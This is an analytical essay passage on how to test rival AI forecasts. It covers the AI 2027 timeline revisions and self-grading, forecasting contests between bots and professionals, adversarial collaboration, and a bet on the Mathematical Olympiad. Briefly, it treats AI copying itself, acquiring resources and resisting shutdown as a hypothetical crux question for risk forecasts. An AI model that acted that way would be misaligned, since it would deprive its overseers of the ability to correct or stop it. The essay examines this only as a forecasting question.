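A forecaster who has moved a predicted date in both directions has a better record than one who has only postponed it, but revisions that bring the date closer deserve the same scrutiny as delays. In April the AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo had cut his requirement for an automated coder from a three-year time horizon at 80% success to a one-year horizon, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had reason to rethink the number, but he lowered the requirement after seeing the performance of a model it was meant to judge.

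In August the team added two other methods. Their favourite, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), is simple enough for anyone to check. It assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals, where u is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo thought that u was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a u of 20. For u − 1 to rise from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, would give November 2027.

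Critics ask for this sort of intermediate prediction. By Kokotajlo's numbers, AI should make those engineers about six times as fast by August 2027. If it makes them only three times as fast, there will be good reason to doubt the forecast long before the date it gives.

Extrapolations from engineers' speed, company revenue and METR's time horizons all gave nearly the same answer. Kokotajlo was struck that they did so "independently", but they were not fully independent, because he had chosen the numbers for each. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the team might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers.

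The November revision relied mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which is a wide range for an estimate the revision relied on so heavily.

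Since August the forecasts have also been conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The team made the change because its members had been forecasting different things without noticing, which is a good reason. But companies pause training for many reasons, and nobody has said how long a pause has to be before the forecast no longer counts, so a two-week pause could wrongly be used to excuse a forecast that was off by two years.

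### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

The AI 2027 team has graded its own scenario more thoroughly than most forecasters do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each measurable quantity had moved with the speed the scenario predicted, so a score of 50% means progress at half the predicted speed. They found that events overall were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data arrived, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

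Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given an average of 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by category and reported the lower figure that resulted. In August the team removed some predictions for 2025 from the calculation, so the February and August results do not cover quite the same set.

Many of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up well. Agents were impressive but unreliable, and they struggled to gain wide use outside programming. The team also listed its errors. The leading American companies were within about two months of each other, while the scenario had put competitors three to nine months behind. AI helped a lot with coding but not much with the rest of AI research. By August 2026 China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies had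 not reached the level of security the scenario described.

The team's largest miss was its prediction of how much the public would care about AI. The survey it had chosen as its measure showed no increase. In August the team wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI did seem to be getting more attention. That may be true, but it is the kind of explanation people think of only after a bad result. If the team committed to a new survey question now, later results could support the explanation.

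A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that some of the scenario's most important claims never receive a grade. People can check revenue or a test score, but until something goes wrong they can't check whether a company's model is "aligned", meaning that it has the goals its makers intended.

Grading the scenario by its pace also assumes that the world is following the scenario's path, only at a different speed. A world in which test scores and spending kept rising but AI never learned to do research well would have received much the same grade so far. The measure closest to the scenario's core claim, how much AI speeds up AI research, was well behind the others in August, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. In November the same team put this measure ahead of schedule. Until METR or someone else repeats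 the measurement at other companies, neither result should count for much.

### Can AI forecast better than trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor's most specific prediction is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think trained people are already close to the irreducible error, which is the error no forecaster could eliminate using the available information.

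Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there was no reason for evolution on the African savannah to produce the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their argument was never about biology. Training, better polls and better tools all improve human forecasts. They deny that forecasting resembles chess, where a machine gains a decisive advantage from computation alone.

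In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that no AI had won it before. The result does not by itself refute the prediction, because the prediction was about trained people working in teams and the winner of any large contest owes something to luck.

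Another Metaculus comparison, on questions from May to August 2026, came much closer to the prediction. It matched a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) reported that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, down from 20 points a year earlier.

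The prediction has narrowly held so far. People who expect fast change would have predicted the speed at which the bots caught up. A ceiling that both teams have reached would explain the tie. If the bots had kept gaining 20 points a year, they would have led by six or seven points in the summer. They did not, which is slight evidence for the ceiling, but the questions differ each season and one season is not enough to tell a ceiling from a pause.

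The word "meaningfully" in the prediction has no number attached, so Narayanan and Kapoor could call almost any lead too small to matter. They also argue that advances in AI improve the human side of the comparison. If the professionals may consult the best bot, they can copy its forecast, and no bot will ever beat them by much. The original wording, which specifies "simple automated tools", rules this out, so it is the version worth testing. If bots clearly beat professionals without advanced AI over several seasons, that would show the prediction was wrong, but it would not be evidence against the claim that organisations change slowly.

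### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd compared a wider set of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. But company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly. The FrontierMath score and the leading companies' revenue both passed typical LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026 months early. Other comparisons in the article include these:

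| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length AI can manage at 80% success, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| When AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
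| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | None seen |

Todd had given only a 7% chance to a solution of that kind by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". This is the deflationary view's clearest failure on a dated prediction, and it concerned the view's core claim, which is about what AI can do.

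The misses are less independent than they look when listed in a table, because a few errors can produce many of them. Todd traces many to one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Forecasters who were unsure predicted results halfway between the old trend and the new one, so they were too low on nearly everything. Another mistake was to expect scores to rise by the same number of percentage points in each period. If a score doubles from 5% to 10% in six months, the same trend will take it to 20% in the next six, but many people would guess 15%.

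The forecast about the economy was right, and both critics of AI hype and believers in fast change made it. In early 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, yet he expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. That favours people who extend trends in AI's abilities, but proponents of the normal-technology view never disputed those trends. Whether anyone has been able to predict how society responds is a more relevant test of their view.

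### What each camp has conceded

In 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI's development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that a reader who missed the publication date could mistake it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its predictions about the technology were eerily accurate. But its predictions about social effects mostly got even the direction wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast discussion with one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as support for their belief that the technology is easier to predict than its effects on society.

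Company forecasts are also bold but short on detail. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, restated the prediction precisely enough to test, and put its probability at about 6%. It also called for predictions about what should happen first, so that people could learn whether the forecast was on track before the deadline.

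Narayanan and Kapoor have retracted fewer forecasts, mostly because they made fewer. They did change their explanation of why AI seems to be spreading so fast. At first they attributed this impression to bias, because people tend to see the change they are living through as larger than past ones. They later decided that bias was only a small part of the explanation. Internet users in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea before they could afford a computer and a connection, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once and people have to decide immediately whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor still think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

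Narayanan and Kapoor have also left themselves less room to explain away a failed forecast. They wrote that the ideas within their worldview, like those within that of *AI 2027*, are so tightly connected that either worldview, if wrong, is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. Kokotajlo can miss by three years and still be right about what matters, but if AI transforms the economy by 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor can't save their forecast by changing a date.

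## Settling assumptions before the evidence arrives

People arguing about a forecast are more likely to agree if they decide before its date what would count as an answer, because afterwards they already know which excuse they need. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered a method called adversarial collaboration because he was frustrated by scholars who talked past each other. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve it, collect that evidence together and publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right.

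The sides in a dispute about AI also have to deal with auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions they might later blame for a failed prediction. Before the evidence arrives, each side should write down every such assumption, estimate how likely it is to be false, and state how far each possible result would change its mind.

### An invented trial of AI bookkeepers

Suppose an optimist is 80% sure that the best AI agents can do a small firm's monthly accounts without help, and a sceptic is only 20% sure. They agree on a trial in which an agent and a human bookkeeper each prepare accounts for the same 100 firms, from the same invoices and bank statements. Accountants judge whether each set is acceptable, without knowing who prepared it. The agent passes if it produces at most five fewer acceptable sets than the bookkeeper. All the records are newer than the model, so they cannot have been in its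 training data.

Another pair might have chosen three or ten instead of five. *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, a real adversarial collaboration, registered 20% as the level at which student support for restrictions would be a problem, and describes the figure as "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". An arbitrary threshold is still useful if both sides accept it before they see the data.

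Next, the optimist and the sceptic list their excuses. The optimist thinks outsiders would have only a 50% chance of setting the agent up well enough to show what it can do. The sceptic expects firms that volunteer to have unusually tidy records, and thinks even an agent that can't do ordinary accounts would have a 30% chance of passing. If both are right, and a capable agent passes only when the set-up is good, a pass is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7, times as probable if the agent has the ability as if it doesn't. A failure is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, times as probable if it lacks the ability. Either result would be such weak evidence that the trial would hardly be worth running.

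But they can still change the design. They give the developer's engineers two weeks and a fixed budget to prepare the agent on other firms' records, so the optimist raises his estimate of the chance of a good set-up to 80%. They also pick the 100 firms at random from the clients of several accountants, so the sceptic lowers his estimate of the chance of an undeserved pass to 5%. A pass now favours ability by 16 to 1 (0.8/0.05), and a failure counts against it by 4.75 to 1 (0.95/0.2).

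| Result | Optimist, 80% before | Sceptic, 20% before | What they agree to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passes | 98% | 80% | The sceptic stops citing bookkeeping as work that AI cannot do |
| The agent fails | 46% | 5% | The optimist may ask for one more trial, with a new set-up and new records |

Under the original design, a failure would have lowered the optimist's confidence only to 74%. If the agent also failed the second trial, the optimist's confidence would drop to about 15%, as long as the two set-ups did not share a fault.

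Either result would fit the normal-technology view. To test that view, the organisers could offer a successful agent to the same firms at a tenth of a bookkeeper's price and count how many were using it a year later.

Intrepid, a large adversarial collaboration, faces the same problem with rival theories of consciousness. As *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains, a theory that an experiment does not directly test may need auxiliary hypotheses to yield any prediction, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction. Intrepid therefore runs different experiments for different theories. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, the leading proponents register their predictions in advance, and the project compares them using a Bayesian method also published in advance.

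### The Forecasting Research Institute's search for a decisive question

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which it defined as human extinction or a collapse without recovery. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

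The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Every two weeks the staff turned about 11 of the best into precise questions, and everyone spent up to ten minutes on each. Four questions then got about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The staff worked out how high participants would put the risk if it did not.

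The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of a yes | Risk estimate now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
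| Yael, worried | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between Blake and Yael is now 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 after a yes and shrink to about 19 after a no. Since both expect a no, the gap would shrink on average by roughly one point, or 5%. Nearly all of the narrowing would come from Yael worrying less after years without bad news.

Some popular topics mattered even less. Whether American economic growth would average 4% or more until 2030 made no difference to the median person's forecast in either group. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance, and the median worried participant 10%, that AI would solve a Millennium problem or one of a few other famous problems by 2030. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs seem to have met this condition in 2026, but by the groups' own forecasts this should barely matter. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if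 AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not, while the worried group's was 20% and about 24%.

These forecasts are fragile. On a question about two disasters caused by AI, the second much larger than the first, the worried group's median estimate of the risk following such disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's. The team may also have missed better questions. But there is a mathematical reason to expect the sceptics' estimates to change little. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% today cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will raise it to 1% later, because the average of their possible later estimates has to equal 0.1%.

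Modest changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Few had abandoned their original theory, but many had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held. All 29 came from finished or nearly finished projects, so the sample is missing people who gave up in frustration.

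If two views give an event the same probability, the Bayes factor is 1, so even a dramatic event favours neither view. When two sides agree about the next few years but disagree widely about later decades, a good short-term forecasting record therefore does not show which side is right about the long term. The sceptics and the worried group both thought that AI would probably be better than people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the sceptics' median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

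In such cases, it helps to look for disagreements about what follows from an event. METR (2025) reported one from a survey of forecasters. The experts thought that if a panel of their peers agreed AI could replace human researchers, AI progress would more likely than not triple in speed. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Measuring the pace of progress after the panel's verdict could resolve this disagreement, but the verdict alone would not.

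### What the two rival teams agreed on

In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research. Members of the *AI 2027* and normal-technology teams spent two days there looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. CSET concluded that new data might not resolve the wider dispute, because each view rests on different assumptions about how AI research works.

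The discussions led to a joint statement in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Kapoor and Narayanan revised it with him. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined roughly as AI that can do almost everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also made several forecasts, some of which 2026 has already begun to test:

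| Shared expectation | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat experts on all the benchmarks companies were then reporting, and perhaps on ARC-AGI-3 | Partly met. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with an adapted set-up. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached only 65% by September |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to reliably do simple tasks such as booking a flight to Paris | Open. None of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees' everyday work |
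| In early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Already wrong for mathematics, if AI may work on problems that people choose |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | On course |

The failed forecast about new science doesn't clearly favour either team, since both made it. Its failure should have surprised the *AI 2027* team less, because its members agreed "only barely" that the world would look much the same in early 2029.

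Some forecasts are also worded in ways that make them hard to prove wrong. Both teams thought it "possible" that AI would master the benchmarks by 2028, and none of the authors "would be that surprised" by a botched flight booking in 2029. Someone who gives such failures a 30% chance could agree with the second statement, and so could someone who gives them 95%. If each author had given a probability, the statement might have revealed a disagreement that could be tested in 2029.

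The statement is more useful where the teams say how they differ. The *AI 2027* team expects companies to fix failures at routine tasks plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor clearly conceded in advance that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful, although they said it might survive if the route to AGI is more gradual.

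The teams promised to keep working on measures that would distinguish the two futures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed its own measures, because benchmark scores may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) introduced CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who give agents long, messy tasks in the real world. In the group's first experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, and a person had to fix one of them.

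### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, looked for something to bet on. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through fairly smooth growth, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. Yudkowsky suggested several developments that seemed more likely on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end, when the winnings would be useless.

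They did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano wrote down what each result would mean. A gold medal would be twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast, and failure about 1.1 times as probable on Christiano's (0.92/0.84). After a gold, Christiano expected to raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He expected no change after a silver medal.

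AI reached the silver standard in 2024 and gold in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. The result suggested that Christiano's 8% was too low, but it was much weaker evidence about sudden jumps. Christiano had warned that the bet tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that both of them were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. A commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given odds even higher than 16%, so a win was not strong evidence for Yudkowsky's particular theory. After the gold medal, another commenter admitted to having "lost track" of the models behind the disagreement.

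Christiano estimated that Yudkowsky had earned a Bayes factor of 2. Five independent wins of that size would give a combined factor of 32, but the two had struggled to find even one bet. Christiano wrote during the discussion that worldviews are rarely falsified "so much as modestly undermined".

### Targets, technicalities and irrelevant questions

If both camps announced that bookkeeping would decide their argument, AI companies would have a reason to train their models for bookkeeping. Passing would then be weaker evidence of how well the models do office work in general. The organisers could instead name 20 jobs and draw one by lot after the companies had released their models. CRUX's conference abstract, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommends studying a few messy tasks in detail, because tasks that software can grade are easy to optimise for. But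 with so few tasks, it is harder to rule out luck.

Technicalities nearly spoiled the Olympiad bet. Its rules came from an existing challenge that required developers to release the AI's code before the contest. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could have the ability without meeting that condition. He and Christiano had also mentioned different deadlines, the end of 2025 and the 2025 contest itself, according to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a prediction market's page. These details did no harm because Christiano was willing to concede, but less friendly opponents would need a third party to settle such disputes.

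Vague questions can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine one defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine one that technically meets the definition in a harmless test. They then disagree sharply about what a yes would mean, although they might react to the actual event in the same way.

People can still revise a theory to fit even a clear result. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that scientists normally do this when new evidence comes in, so expensive adversarial collaborations may not eliminate any theory. A written forecast at least makes the revision visible. If an optimist promised to drop to 46% after a failed trial but makes an excuse instead, everyone can see that the excuse came after the result.

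Narayanan and Kapoor object that detailed scenarios are meaningful only within the rival worldview. This objection applies to one common way of settling assumptions before the evidence arrives. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they do not share Scott Alexander's cruxes, such as recursive self-improvement.

Their objection is a good reason not to write a full history of 2035, because a story with 20 independent details, each 80% likely, has only about a 1% chance of being entirely right. But it doesn't justify refusing to answer a single question about something people can count, such as whether most small firms will still pay a person to do their accounts two years after a cheap agent passes the bookkeeping trial. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption suggests an answer, and they could put a probability on it without accepting anything else in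 *AI 2027*.
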